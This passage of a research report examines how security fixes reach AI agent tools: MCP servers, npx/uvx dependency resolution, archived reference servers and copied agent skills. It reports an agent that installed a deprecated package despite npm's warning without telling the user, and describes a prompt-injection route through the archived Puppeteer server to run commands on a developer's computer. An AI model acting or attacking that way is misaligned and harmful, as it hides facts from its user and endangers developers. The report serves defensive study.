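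Google's case is the best documented, because Google published an advisory. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without restriction and did not check the network addresses it contacted. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses and guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server makes its request.

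JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. According to Mohiuddin, one checked the requested domain against a list of permitted ones, while the other fetched any address it received. The bank's developers had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. They introduced the flaw when they extended it, so no update from Amazon could have repaired the bank's copy.

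The five cases support Mohiuddin's prediction that unrelated teams would make this mistake, but they do not show how common it is because he went looking for it. As a rough estimate, the scanner in Kraishan's census found code that fetches unchecked addresses in 191 of the 14,353 servers (1.3%), or about 1% after correction for false alarms. A simple pattern search like this one could easily miss a subtle case like Google's, where the weakness lay in how the program handled redirects.

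A mistake repeated across servers takes more work to clear up than a flaw in a shared library. One advisory for a library flaw covers every program that uses an affected version, and a scanner can find those programs automatically. With these servers, somebody had to find and report each flaw, and each organisation had to write its own fix. Mohiuddin says that five MCP servers run by US federal agencies, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings. If server authors all used one well-tested library for fetching addresses, a single fix could work for all of them, but each server would then have its own patch lag.

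### Archived servers that AI agents still install

In the cases so far, somebody could write a repair, but some of the best-known MCP servers no longer have a maintainer. When Anthropic introduced the protocol, it also published reference servers, examples that connected a language model to services such as GitHub, Slack and PostgreSQL databases. The Model Context Protocol project's README now lists seven current reference servers, including the Fetch server, and thirteen archived ones. The archive carries a notice that "No security updates or bug fixes will be provided", which the server directory Glama reproduces on its page for *MCP-Brave-Search*.

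The packages remained available on npm without that warning. In May 2026, a developer who signs as wei pointed out to the project's maintainers that several had gone over a year without a release, and asked them to mark the packages as deprecated. The PostgreSQL server's latest release was 541 days old, from early December 2024, less than two weeks after the protocol was introduced. The latest releases of the GitHub and Puppeteer servers were 416 and 382 days old. None of these packages listed its source repository, so someone who found one on npm had no link to the archive notice.

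*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Glow Labs, a security company's research group, examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents were still installing such servers. Glow Labs named the pattern MCPhantom. In one example, a developer asked an agent to set up an MCP server for GitHub, and the agent chose the archived reference server instead of the one GitHub maintains. The researchers saw the same pattern in five products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

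The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. The 98% is not the share of all MCP installations that involve a deprecated server, which the study did not measure.

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same problem with other software. It explains that an old tool may have ten years of tutorials, answers and example code behind it, while its replacement has six months of announcements and new documentation. A model trained on this material tends to suggest the old tool. Microsoft offers this explanation without a measurement, and the reference servers had been public for only about six months before their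 maintainers archived them in May 2025, so they had less of a head start over their replacements.

The old names may come from documentation as well as training data. In an April 2026 copy of the README, the sample configuration for Claude Desktop still started the GitHub and PostgreSQL servers, although the same file listed both as archived. An agent or a person who followed the official example would have installed two servers with no maintainer. The Extensionizr template spread old copies of jQuery in a similar way.

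### Flaws that nobody will repair

Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the archived servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent reads, to make the agent start another program instead of the browser. That program can run any command on the developer's computer. The developer has already given the agent permission to browse, and the agent's software treats the request to start the program as part of browsing. Nobody has seen attackers use the flaw so far.

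The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope and replied that they no longer maintained the server. This is consistent with Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which excludes even the current reference servers from vulnerability reports because they are teaching examples. The maintainers offered to look into marking the npm package as deprecated, which produces a warning but does not block installation. A warning may have little effect on an agent. In one session, an agent checked npm, was told the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

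Since July 2025, people and automated systems have fetched the deprecated packages in Glow Labs' count from npm over 17.3 million times, or roughly a million times a month, all after the archiving. Five of them are among npm's hundred most popular MCP packages. The number of people affected must be far smaller, because one person can download a package many times and automated builds add to the total. The download count also does not show how many downloads came from agents, since people who set up a server in early 2025 may still be using the same configuration.

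The vulnerability lifetime of these four flaws has no natural end, because a copy stops being vulnerable only when its user stops using it, and new downloads keep adding copies. Anyone who knows an archived npm package's name can still download it, whereas nobody new can install an extension from the Chrome store once it has been removed. Even users who always fetch the newest version get the vulnerable code, because the replacement has a different name and updating doesn't install it. Semgrep, which makes a security scanner for code, moved its MCP server from a separate repository into its main program, so anyone still using the separate server has to notice the change and switch.

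Common security products are also likely to miss these installations. The server starts through npx, so it does not appear in the dependency list that a scanner reads, and the four flaws have no CVE numbers to match. Software that monitors a computer for attacks would treat the installation as an ordinary program fetching a public package at the developer's request.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, sees several ways to solve the problem. Companies that make coding agents could block deprecated servers, including those already installed, or warn users about them, but each company would have to do so separately. Model developers could update what their models have learned, but Cohen considers this unlikely because of the cost. Package owners could repair the flaws, which he calls the only measure that protects people who keep using the servers. Security companies, including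 Glow, could also intervene on the user's computer.

A new npm release from the package owners looks the most effective option, because it would reach many users who have not pinned an older version, but the maintainers have already declined to do this. Agent makers could act sooner by blocking new installations of archived servers, since the official list is short and public, but this would not affect copies that people start from old configuration files.

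A user might be able to reduce the danger without new code from the maintainers. SpellSmith, a method that Shi and colleagues developed, rewrites the tool descriptions that a language model reads so that they name the risky operations and the inputs to refuse. It then asks the model to reconsider each call before making it. In a test on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts based on the 53 flaws, SpellSmith reduced the attack success rate from 56.6% to 0.04%. Describing the wrong flaw, combined with the second check, still reduced the rate to 0.17%, so most of the benefit did not depend on identifying the right one. These results come from one model and a fixed set of prompts, and the flaw remains in the server, where an attacker who gets past the model could still exploit it.

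## Whether an installed tool picks up fixed libraries by itself

The archived servers will get no more fixes to their own code, but a user's copy may still receive newer libraries. A browser extension's package includes its libraries, so a user gets newer ones only when the extension itself is updated. The npm or Python package of an MCP server usually contains only the author's code and a list of the libraries it needs, with the acceptable versions of each. A launcher on the user's computer, typically npx or uvx, reads this list and downloads the libraries separately, so they can be newer than the server.

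In Kraishan's census of registered servers, 73.1% of the version records named a package to install, 35.9% gave the address of a server that someone else runs, and some did both. Some of the packages are container images, which npx and uvx can't start, so the share they can start is probably a little below 73%.

### What happens when an agent starts a tool

An AI application's configuration file holds the command for starting each server. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* gives the form that most servers' instructions use: the command npx, the option "-y" and the name of the package, with no version. A more careful user might write this entry for the Fetch server:

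```
"fetch": {
  "command": "uvx",
  "args": ["mcp-server-fetch@2025.4.7"]
}
```

The application runs this command whenever it starts the server, and the launcher then goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads which version the command asks for, which may be an exact version, a range or none at all.
2. It checks whether it already has a suitable copy in its cache.
3. If not, it chooses a version of the tool, then a version of each library the tool declares, then of each library those libraries need. It normally takes the newest version that satisfies every declared range.
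4. It downloads these packages into a folder separate from the user's other software.
5. It starts the tool.

The number after the @ sign in the example fixes the version of only one package. The Fetch server sets no upper limit on the version of ReadabiliPy, so uvx may install a different version each time it reaches step 3. Two colleagues with identical configuration files could therefore run the same Fetch server with different library versions.

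How often a launcher gets to step 3 depends on its rules for reusing a copy. According to *Tools*, by the company Astral, its launcher uvx takes the newest release of a tool on the first run and then reuses the cached one. It looks again if the user requests a different version, adds "@latest" to the name, or prunes or refreshes the cache. Astral treats the cached environment as disposable, and uvx builds another when it is missing. If the user has installed the tool permanently with a separate command, uvx runs that copy by default.

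npx first looks in the project folder where it is running. npm's documentation says that a request without a version matches whatever copy the project has, while a request with a version has to match exactly. If nothing matches there, npx turns to a cache of its own. npx usually asks before it installs a package, but the "-y" option skips the question, and npx also goes ahead when there is no terminal for a person to answer from.

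jeff-an (2024), in *[BUG] npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match*, reported that on some machines npx kept running an old copy of a tool even though the command allowed any version 1 release. An npm maintainer explained that npx stores each copy under the full text of the request, so "tool@1.0.12" and "tool@^1" have separate cache entries. He could not reproduce the problem at first, but later pointed to a line of code where the bug probably was. Only clearing the npx cache reliably helped, and npm had no command for that at the time. It now has commands to list and delete cached copies.

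Even when npx works as intended, it can keep old libraries for a long time. A note on a code change that npm merged in April 2026 explains that npx skips installation if the cached copy of a tool is the same release that the request now resolves to. npx doesn't compare the tool's libraries. A server pinned to an exact version always matches its cached copy, so it keeps the libraries from its first launch until somebody clears the cache or edits the request.

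| Request | Version of the tool | Versions of its libraries |
|---|---|---|
| npx, exact version | Constant | Constant until someone clears the cache |
| npx, no version | Newest release that suits the user's Node.js | Can change when npx installs a new release of the tool |
| uvx, exact version | Constant | Can change when uvx builds a new environment |
| uvx, no version | Newest at the first run, then the cached one | Can change when uvx builds a new environment |
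| uvx, "@latest" | Newest | Can change at any start |

### Ranges and settings that hold a library back

A launcher that chooses versions again can only choose among those that the declared ranges allow. Aident's *MCP SDK npm Audit Wants a Downgrade* describes a case in the official TypeScript kit for building MCP servers. The kit uses an adapter that connects the web framework Hono to Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The repaired adapter was version 2.0.5, but the kit's range, "^1.19.9", excluded version 2.0.0 and above. Rebuilding could not bring in the fix until the kit's maintainers widened the range in release 1.30.0.

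After that, whether a server could get the fix automatically depended on which releases of the kit its author had allowed. A server that accepted any newer 1.x release could pick up 1.30.0, and the repaired adapter with it, at its next rebuild without its author doing anything, but a server pinned to an exact earlier release could not. A fix is blocked if any link in the chain of dependencies has a version range that excludes it.

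The installed version of Node.js can also keep a user on an old release of the tool. If the newest release of a package excludes that version, npx goes back through older releases until it finds one that doesn't. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) reports a test in which an agent used npx to create a project for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform. The newest release of the generator was 1.23.0, but npx ran 1.11.0, from July 2020. The old release had no restriction on Node.js versions, so npm treated it as compatible with all of them. The agent had information that 1.23.0 was current, but it carried on because the command had succeeded. The generator was not an MCP server, but npx applies the same rule to MCP servers.

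An npm author could also fix library versions for everyone who installed a package by including a lock file called npm-shrinkwrap.json. Version 12 of npm, released in 2026, ignores this file, so some older tools may start to receive newer libraries the next time they are installed, even though their authors meant to prevent this. In the release notes, npm directs authors who still want fixed versions to a setting that bundles the libraries inside the package.

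### Corelight's test of pinned servers

The best evidence on how often libraries change in practice comes from one administrator's workstation at Corelight, a network security company, described in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026). The workstation's AI assistants started their MCP servers with uvx, and every configuration entry named an exact release, package version or Git commit. One server still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, though its configuration did not change. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for login tokens and the MCP development kit.

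One of the servers, a community project, had a published lock file with hashes, but uvx did not use it. uvx installed from the package's declared dependencies, so it chose versions of the roughly 60 packages the server depended on again each time it rebuilt the environment. A user who had seen the lock file in the project's source code could reasonably have believed that it applied.

An assistant started one of the servers 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a cached environment, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every two days. That is more than Astral's documentation implies, since a pinned version never changes and people seldom clear a cache that often. This may be because uvx sometimes works out the library versions again and builds another environment if they differ.

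Vulnerabilities don't last as long when the fixed library falls within the tool's declared ranges, because two of the delays described earlier disappear: the tool's maintainer doesn't have to adopt the fix or publish a release. The remaining delays are the time until the library itself is fixed and the time until the next rebuild, which came after about two days on this workstation. By comparison, as of July 2026 Joplin's web clipper had gone about sixteen months without a release containing the fixed Readability.js.

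The two-day figure comes from one busy machine, though, and a server that someone starts once a month will take longer to pick up new versions. Corelight also counted only version changes, so although a third of the packages changed, it is unclear how many of the changes fixed a known vulnerability, or whether any package with a known flaw went unchanged.

Corelight treated the changes as a danger. The workstation's servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in one week, so any code among their dependencies runs with an administrator's access. A release containing an attacker's malicious code would arrive by the same route as a fix. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a case where this happened.

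Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them (66%) fetched dependencies from a public registry. The share that update their libraries by themselves is lower, because some of the 23 fetch only when someone installs them or builds a container image, rather than at every launch. The 35 were also not a random sample. James Lagermann, the Corelight director who found the changes, says every administrator he has talked to had at least one server that fetches dependencies from a public registry. If two-thirds of servers work this way, anyone who runs several would be likely to have one.

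### Freezing the libraries

The same team showed that a user can stop the changes. They pinned five servers to a commit, installed each once from a lock file with hashes, switched off update checks and started the servers directly instead of through uvx. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages still matched the one from installation day.

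When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were relevant to security. Because this gap existed on the first day, it shows how far the project's lock file had fallen behind. The older packages were not necessarily vulnerable, but any new flaw in them would remain until someone updated the lock file and reinstalled the server.

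Lagermann recommends that users follow the update advice of each server's maintainers. A vulnerability check runs every night on the servers he maintains, and he installs any needed updates the next morning. That may well be quicker than waiting for uvx to rebuild, but it requires a maintainer who does this every day. His recommendation doesn't help users of archived servers, which have no maintainers left to advise them.

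Lagermann also informed the maintainers or distributors of the 23 servers. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and another vendor is completely repackaging its server. If many vendors respond by shipping locked dependencies, their users will be safer from poisoned releases but will depend more on the vendor for every library fix.

### Library fixes for abandoned tools

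An abandoned MCP server can still get fixed libraries, but an abandoned browser extension cannot. The archived PostgreSQL server was last released in December 2024. Someone who installs it on a new computer two years later gets the old server code, but the launcher picks the newest libraries that the server's version ranges allow, which may include fixes from the previous week. An extension last published on the same day would still contain the libraries it was published with.

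This helps new installations more than existing ones, at least with npx. If the author has stopped publishing, even a request without a version always leads to the same final release, which npx finds in its cache and doesn't reinstall. A developer who has started the same abandoned server every day since early 2025 could still have the libraries of early 2025, while someone who clears the cache gets current ones. This follows from npm's description of the cache, and nobody appears to have checked how old the cached copies on people's computers are.

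Newer libraries can also break an old tool. A range with no upper limit, such as the Fetch server's requirement for ReadabiliPy, allows major releases that the tool's author never tested. A maintained project can adapt its code or narrow the range, but users of an abandoned one have to find an older combination that works, and may well pin it. Narrow ranges avoid such failures but also exclude any fix that comes only in a major release, as with the Hono adapter. An author who is about to stop maintaining a server has to choose between these two problems.

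### Flaws that newer libraries leave in place

Resolving dependencies at launch can update the libraries a tool uses, but a flaw in the tool's own code remains until the user runs a fixed release. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes such a flaw in the reference MCP server for Git, the system programmers use to record changes to code. Users can restrict this server to one repository, but if a subfolder contained a file pointing to a repository elsewhere, an agent could read and change that repository too. The maintainers published an advisory and released a fix on 28 October 2026.

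The project's instructions use uvx to start the server without specifying a version. Under Astral's rules, a new user gets the fixed release, but a user with a cached copy may keep running the old one. An entry pinned to an earlier release keeps the flaw even if uvx updates that release's dependencies. The simplest remedy for users unsure which release they have is to clear the cache or request the newest release once.

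Updating a library doesn't always remove its flaws. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises five advisories that the maintainers of the MCP TypeScript SDK published on 20 October 2026. For three of them, installing the fixed version isn't enough.

| Flaw | Severity | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One client can receive another client's answer | High | Update, and change code that shares one server object between clients |
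| A server accepts login tokens meant for other services | Medium | Update, and switch on a new check |
| A single request can exhaust the server's memory | High | Update, and set a limit |
| A client sends keys and data on to another site after a redirect | Medium | Update |
| Experimental tasks lack a link to the session that created them | High | Update |

The first flaw comes from how MCP matches answers to requests. Each client numbers its requests from zero, so two clients will both send a request numbered 0. If the server's developer has connected both clients to one server object created at startup, the kit could deliver the first client's answer to the second. The example code for four of the kit's official companion packages used this arrangement until the maintainers corrected it, so many developers may have copied it.

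The fixed version, 2.3.0, prevents the object from being shared, so a server that relied on sharing stops working properly until its developer rewrites that part. If the server has been abandoned, an automatic update would stop the leak but leave the server broken. That is arguably safer, but the user is likely to go back to the old version. The rewrite also closes the leak without the update, so a list of installed versions can also show a safe server as vulnerable.

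The other two that need extra work are easier to miss because the server runs normally after the update. The new check on login tokens and the new limit on the size of tool inputs are both off by default. Until the limit is on, a single request within the standard size of 4 MiB can crash the server, and the sender needs no credentials. The token check works only if the developer tells the kit which service to expect and also passes it the service each token was issued for. If the developer does only the first, the server rejects every request. A scanner that compares version numbers with advisories would report both flaws as fixed once version 2.3.0 was installed.

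A similar leak between clients had also appeared earlier, in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the kit, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Cornelißen says the 1.x series is free of the problem from 1.26.0. The October advisory covers the separate 2.x series, so a developer who fixed the leak in February and later moved to 2.x could have reintroduced it.

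The five flaws affect programs that communicate over HTTP. The advisories exclude the local servers that npx and uvx usually start, which exchange messages directly with the AI application on the same computer. Most users of local servers therefore had nothing to do in October, but anyone who operated a server for others had to examine its code.

### Containers and desktop bundles

Some local servers come in packages that contain fixed versions of their libraries, as browser extensions do. A container image includes the libraries, and a launcher on the user's computer does not check for newer versions of them. Docker builds each local server in its MCP catalogue from one fixed Git commit, so that nobody can change the code without a visible change in the catalogue. An outdated library in a container image stays there until someone builds a new image and the user downloads it. One-click bundles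 for desktop AI applications usually contain their libraries too.

A container command that requests the "latest" image may run an old copy. SafeDep's *pinner mcp*, an MCP server that helps developers pin the versions of other software, has a suggested configuration that runs the image labelled "latest". SafeDep updates that label automatically in its registry, but the command runs the copy already on the user's computer. Users who never download the new image themselves keep the libraries that came with their first download.

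### Servers that someone else runs

The operator of a remote server can deliver a fix to every user with one deployment, including users who would never have updated a local copy. The operator's pins and lock files determine whether a deployment changes the libraries, which normally stay the same between deployments.

*Exposed by Design* comes closest to measuring how long vulnerable remote servers stay online. It reports four searches for MCP servers on the open internet in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 271 were still responding on 24 July and 193 (41.6%) had vanished. The 24 July search also found 25 servers that were not among the 464. The paper suggests ordinary reasons for the losses, such as temporary test versions, restarts on free hosting services and laptops going offline.

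The rate cannot have continued for long. If 41.6% of the remaining servers had vanished every three days, fewer than 1% would have been left after a month. The 464 were more likely a mixture of servers that existed for a few hours or days and others that people ran for months. The steep start of a survival curve for remote servers would mostly reflect the temporary ones.

Servers with the worst problems were less likely to disappear. The paper rated 41 servers critical, mainly because anyone could make them run commands without logging in. Nine of these (22%) were gone after three days, compared with 43% of the other 423, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The paper attributes this to people using the dangerous servers for real work and therefore keeping them running, which seems plausible but is untested.

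The paper's introduction says that the nine servers "were remediated or decommissioned", but its results section acknowledges that a disappearance cannot confirm a repair. A server that has gone offline may return at another address with the same flaw. In Kraishan's census, 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with more than one version, had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP does not notify existing users of such a move. A study of remote servers would need to recognise the same server after a move, or it would wrongly record a removal and a new arrival.

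Early responses to the paper's 68 vulnerability reports ranged from a fix within a day to no reply for weeks. A few developers had abandoned the source code while the server stayed online. Abandoned remote servers are worse than abandoned local ones, because no launcher will fetch newer libraries for them, and their users cannot rebuild the environment or see that it is out of date.

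## Agent skills that are copied and rarely list their dependencies

npx and uvx can bring newer libraries to an MCP server because its package lists the libraries it needs. Agent skills usually have no such list. The specification published by Agent Skills requires only a name and a description and treats a version number as optional. People often install a skill by copying its folder into a project, and the copy may contain nothing that shows where it came from.

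### How a copy loses its source

In *Managing AI agent skills at scale* (2026), Rajiv Pant, a software executive who publishes skills for others to use, describes how two copies of one skill diverged within a week. He noticed this five days after releasing 22 skills. The skill, a morning checklist, was stored both in a source repository and in the folder from which his agent loaded it. The installed copy had new steps for logging in to Slack, and the source had a new step for checking dependencies. His installer detected the difference, warned him and then overwrote the installed copy.

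Pant could compare the two versions because he owned both, but someone who copies a stranger's skill often can't. Jia and colleagues cite a report from the Claude Code community that people share skills as snapshots, without a record of the original repository, path or version. Without the repository and path, the new owner doesn't know where to look for a newer copy, and without the version they can't tell whether theirs is out of date. If the original author later fixes a dangerous script, the fix has no way to reach the copy.

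An extension with an old copy of jQuery has a similar problem, but a scanner such as Retire.js can recognise that copy by its version. A scanner can't do this for a skill with no version number. Names don't help much either. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other skill, nearly always with different contents.

Skills have two advantages over extensions. A user can correct a skill's text without waiting for a store release. The packages a skill needs are also usually outside its folder, because the instructions tell the agent to install them. Copying a skill therefore freezes its instructions and scripts but not necessarily its packages.

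### How many skills are copies

In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a detector that estimates the probability that two SKILL.md files are clones by comparing their metadata, prose and code separately. They ran it on 137,470 skills, using a threshold at which about 98% of the pairs it reported in a labelled test were real clones. It found at least one clone for 66.8% of the skills, and the two skills had different authors in 95.3% of the clone pairs.

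Most clones are not exact. Only 14.6% of the files were redundant identical copies, and 97% of the pairs of skills that shared a name differed. One developer had copied a spreadsheet skill of about 10,600 characters and added 2,700 characters telling the agent to load the developer's own settings first. Searching for identical files would miss this copy, and replacing it with a repaired original would delete the additions.

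These figures are uncertain. Two similar skills may have a common source, or two people may have written much the same instructions independently. The detector also placed 61,651 skills, 45% of the total, in a single cluster. They cannot all be variants of one skill, so the detector probably linked them in chains, where A is like B and B is like C. Zhu and colleagues' estimate of only 56,043 distinct skills in the collection is therefore probably too low. The share of identical files is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues found a share of only 0.52% in a much larger collection from SkillsMP, a marketplace that Zhu and colleagues also used, and neither paper explains the difference.

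A cloned skill doesn't necessarily share the flaws of the skills it is linked to. Zhu and colleagues searched the skills for six kinds of security-relevant code and found 938 matches, many of them attack examples in skills for security testers. The matching skills had 16,587 clone links, and the other skill contained the same kind of code in only 16% of them. The share was between 8% and 12% for the three kinds closest to ordinary programming flaws (passwords or keys written into the code, command injection and unsafe evaluation of user input). The links don't show which skill was copied from which, so it is unclear whether the other authors removed the code or never had it. Someone who finds a flaw in one skill can use the links to decide which others to check first.

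Copies of a skill can also remain available after security companies report it as malicious. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, a skill that had already been reported, in another developer's repository, where other skills could still call them.

### Recovering dependencies from prose

Jia and colleagues wrote a program, SkillDepAnalyzer, to work out what a skill depends on. It first separates a skill's metadata from its body and collects every possible sign of a dependency, such as a "requires" field, an installation command or a sentence that mentions another skill.

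The program then counts any installation command as a dependency without further checks. If the text only mentions a package, the program counts it when a registry has a package of exactly that name and the surrounding words imply that the skill needs it. To identify dependencies on other skills, it compares repositories and paths as well as names, because many skills share a name. It leaves doubtful cases out of the results.

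Finally, the program follows the dependencies it has accepted, looking up the packages that each package needs and analysing each referenced skill in the same way. Skills sometimes refer back to one another, so it keeps a list of those it has visited and doesn't analyse them again.

To test the program, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills. One recorded 1,583 and the other 1,590, and 1,581 of these matched. Of the dependencies that SkillDepAnalyzer reported, 92% were correct (its precision), and it found 98% of those in the agreed list (its recall). The usual combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

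F1 = 2 × 0.92 × 0.98 / (0.92 + 0.98) ≈ 0.95

Five ordinary package-inventory tools scored between 0.18 and 0.25 overall. These tools look only for packages, so every skill and online service they miss lowers their overall score. On packages alone they scored 0.40 to 0.58, compared with 0.93 for SkillDepAnalyzer. A language model given the same task scored 0.52 overall. On a second set of 100 skills with dependencies three to five levels deep, SkillDepAnalyzer again scored 0.95.

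Jia and colleagues chose the 500 skills to include enough dependencies of each type, rather than at random. Most public skills have no dependencies, so errors could make up a larger share of the program's findings when it runs on all skills.

### Dependencies that skills don't declare

SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, and Jia and colleagues managed to download 1,434,046 of them.

| What the skill has | Share of skills |
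|---|---|
| Description | 99.52% |
| Name | 99.49% |
| Version number | 20.12% |
| Licence | 11.25% |
| Metadata field for dependencies | 1.40% |
| At least one dependency of any type | 36.60% |
| Dependency on an external service | 22.25% |
| Dependency on a software package | 15.48% |
| Dependency on another skill | 8.92% |

Fewer than 4% of the skills that have dependencies declare them in a metadata field, even assuming that every skill with such a field really has dependencies. Leaving the field out is not necessarily careless, since an agent can usually follow an installation command in the text. But a scanner that reads only the metadata will miss almost all of these dependencies.

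Agent skills often inherit packages from other skills. Jia and colleagues counted every case in which a skill depends on an npm package, directly or indirectly, and in 71.87% of them the skill had inherited the package from another skill. For Python packages the share was 73.33%. The npm package rimraf, which deletes folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it.

The most extreme case is windows-95-web-designer, a skill that declares no packages and refers to three other skills. Those three refer to more skills, many of which install packages that need further packages. Following all the references leads to 1,754 packages. The agent could end up installing all of these, but a given session may need none of them, because an agent typically opens a referenced skill only when the task calls for it. npm, by contrast, installs a package's dependencies along with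 it. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) makes a similar point, that a skill's full set of dependencies need not exist even when the agent activates it.

This skill is unusual, since the median ratio of inherited packages to direct dependencies was zero. The high overall share comes partly from groups of skills that refer to one another. One suite about storing Bitcoin has 140 such skills. If only one of them installed a package, the count would show 140 skills that reach it, 139 of them by inheritance.

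### What the axios figures mean

Jia and colleagues also looked for packages that attackers had once used to spread malicious code. One was axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests, which had a new version that contained an attacker's code. The study found that 3,413 skills depend on axios, only 68 of them directly. The other 3,345 (98%) inherit it, largely through installation commands in other skills.

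The study counted 3,413 skills that lead to axios, whichever version they would install. Other releases of axios did not contain the attacker's code, so the count does not show how many skills run a malicious or vulnerable version. For a skill to have caused harm, an agent would have had to load it, follow its references to the skill that installs axios, and run the command while the poisoned release was available. Nobody has measured how often that happened. The figures do show that a developer who checked one of these skills for axios by reading that skill alone would nearly always miss it.

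Jia and colleagues blame installation commands that don't specify a version, because these install whichever version the registry or computer provides. This is dangerous on the day of an attack, but on most other days the same command can shorten a vulnerability's lifetime, because an agent that installs a package on a clean computer normally gets the newest release, with its fixes. These commands are less reliable than a launcher because pip, for example, keeps a package that is already installed.

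In *using scripts*, the maintainers of the Agent Skills format advise skill authors to pin exact versions in commands, as in "npx eslint@9.0.0". A copied skill keeps the pinned version until the owner of that copy edits it, so a package with a flaw can last as long as an old jQuery file in an extension.

### How often authors revise or remove skills

No published study has followed a group of skills with known flaws until somebody fixed or removed them, so there is no survival curve for skills. Two studies have traced how skills change, which gives some idea of how many authors would be available to fix a flaw.

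Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, sampled 7,959 skill files from 1,500 repositories and found a second version for 40% of them. The true share is higher, because they counted files as unrevised when they couldn't download the repository. Most skills were less than a year old, so many authors may not have had a reason to revise them yet. The number of shell commands detected rose in 12% of the revised skills and fell in 4%. Changing only a version number inside an existing command doesn't affect this count, so the study doesn't measure how often authors update pinned packages.

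*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 84,200 skills, but included only files with more than three commits, which leaves out the most neglected ones. Even among these more active skills, 58.5% had fewer than five revisions after their creation. When an author did revise a skill again, the next change came within a week in 83.1% of cases. That figure covers only the gaps between changes that happened, so a skill revised three times in one week and then abandoned would contribute only short gaps, and the months since would not count.

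Some of the revisions were meant to improve security. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on the versions before and after 876 such changes. With Cisco's scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the changes and rose after 12.5%. With Snyk's, it fell after 10.8% and rose after 7.3%. In the remaining cases it stayed the same. Some authors may have fixed problems that the scanners don't look for, but these results are weak evidence that skills become safer with revision. The changes also came from skills with more than ten commits in fairly popular repositories, which probably get more attention than most.

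The number of dead listings is the closest thing to a count of removals. Jia and colleagues could not download 12.6% of the skills on SkillsMP because the link no longer worked, the owner had made the repository private or the content was otherwise missing. Their single snapshot doesn't show when these skills became unavailable or account for copies, which keep working after the original has gone.

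### Keeping the link to the source

Newer tools record where a skill came from. In April 2026, GitHub added a "gh skill" command to its command-line program (GitHub, 2026). When a user installs a skill with it, the command writes the source repository, the version and a hash of the folder's contents into SKILL.md, so this information stays with the file if someone copies it to another project.

The update command compares the recorded hash with the current one in the source repository and offers the new version if they differ. For a skill that somebody copied by hand, it asks the user for the source and records it for next time, according to GitHub's *gh skill update*. The command skips pinned skills. Users still have to run it, and it can only find changes in the repository named in the file. If that repository is a modified copy of someone else's skill, the original author's fix reaches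 users only after the owner of the copy adopts it.

Many users have also edited their copies, as Pant had. His solution was to record the exact commit each copy came from. An agent can then retrieve that version and compare it with the user's copy and the latest original to see what changed in each. The agent keeps compatible changes and asks the user about the rest. This seems a sensible way to handle modified skills, although Pant offers his own collection as an example and did not test how often the agent merges them correctly.

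Lock files can also identify exactly which skill a project has. Vercel's tool for installing skills records each skill's source, path and folder hash, according to Skills CLI's *lock files*. The Flutter project, which makes a toolkit for building apps, requires contributors to install outside skills with that tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a file that also records the versions of other skills that a skill needs. But an unpinned installation command inside a locked skill can still fetch a different package version each time it runs.

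Microsoft's Agent Package Manager lists skills and MCP servers together as dependencies and has a lock file. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu et al., 2026) found 126 public repositories that used it by June 2026. Only 11 had replaced their existing agent files with managed packages, and 78 contained both managed files and files maintained by hand. Developers had changed 83.9% of the dependency lists in at most three commits. Of the 31 lists with more changes, 87.1% had gained dependencies, but only 51.6% had changed a dependency's version. Developers may update somewhat more often than this, because the count leaves out any updates that altered only the lock file.

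Jia and colleagues propose a manifest with separate fields for skills, packages and services, each with its source and version, and an audit command that checks the whole chain for known flaws. This would cover the packages that existing skill lock files miss, but skill authors would have to fill in the manifest, and so far hardly any use even the informal fields. A program like SkillDepAnalyzer could draft the manifest from the skill's text. Its test results suggest that roughly one entry in twelve would be wrong, and the author would need to correct those.

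## Model-serving libraries and the projects built on them

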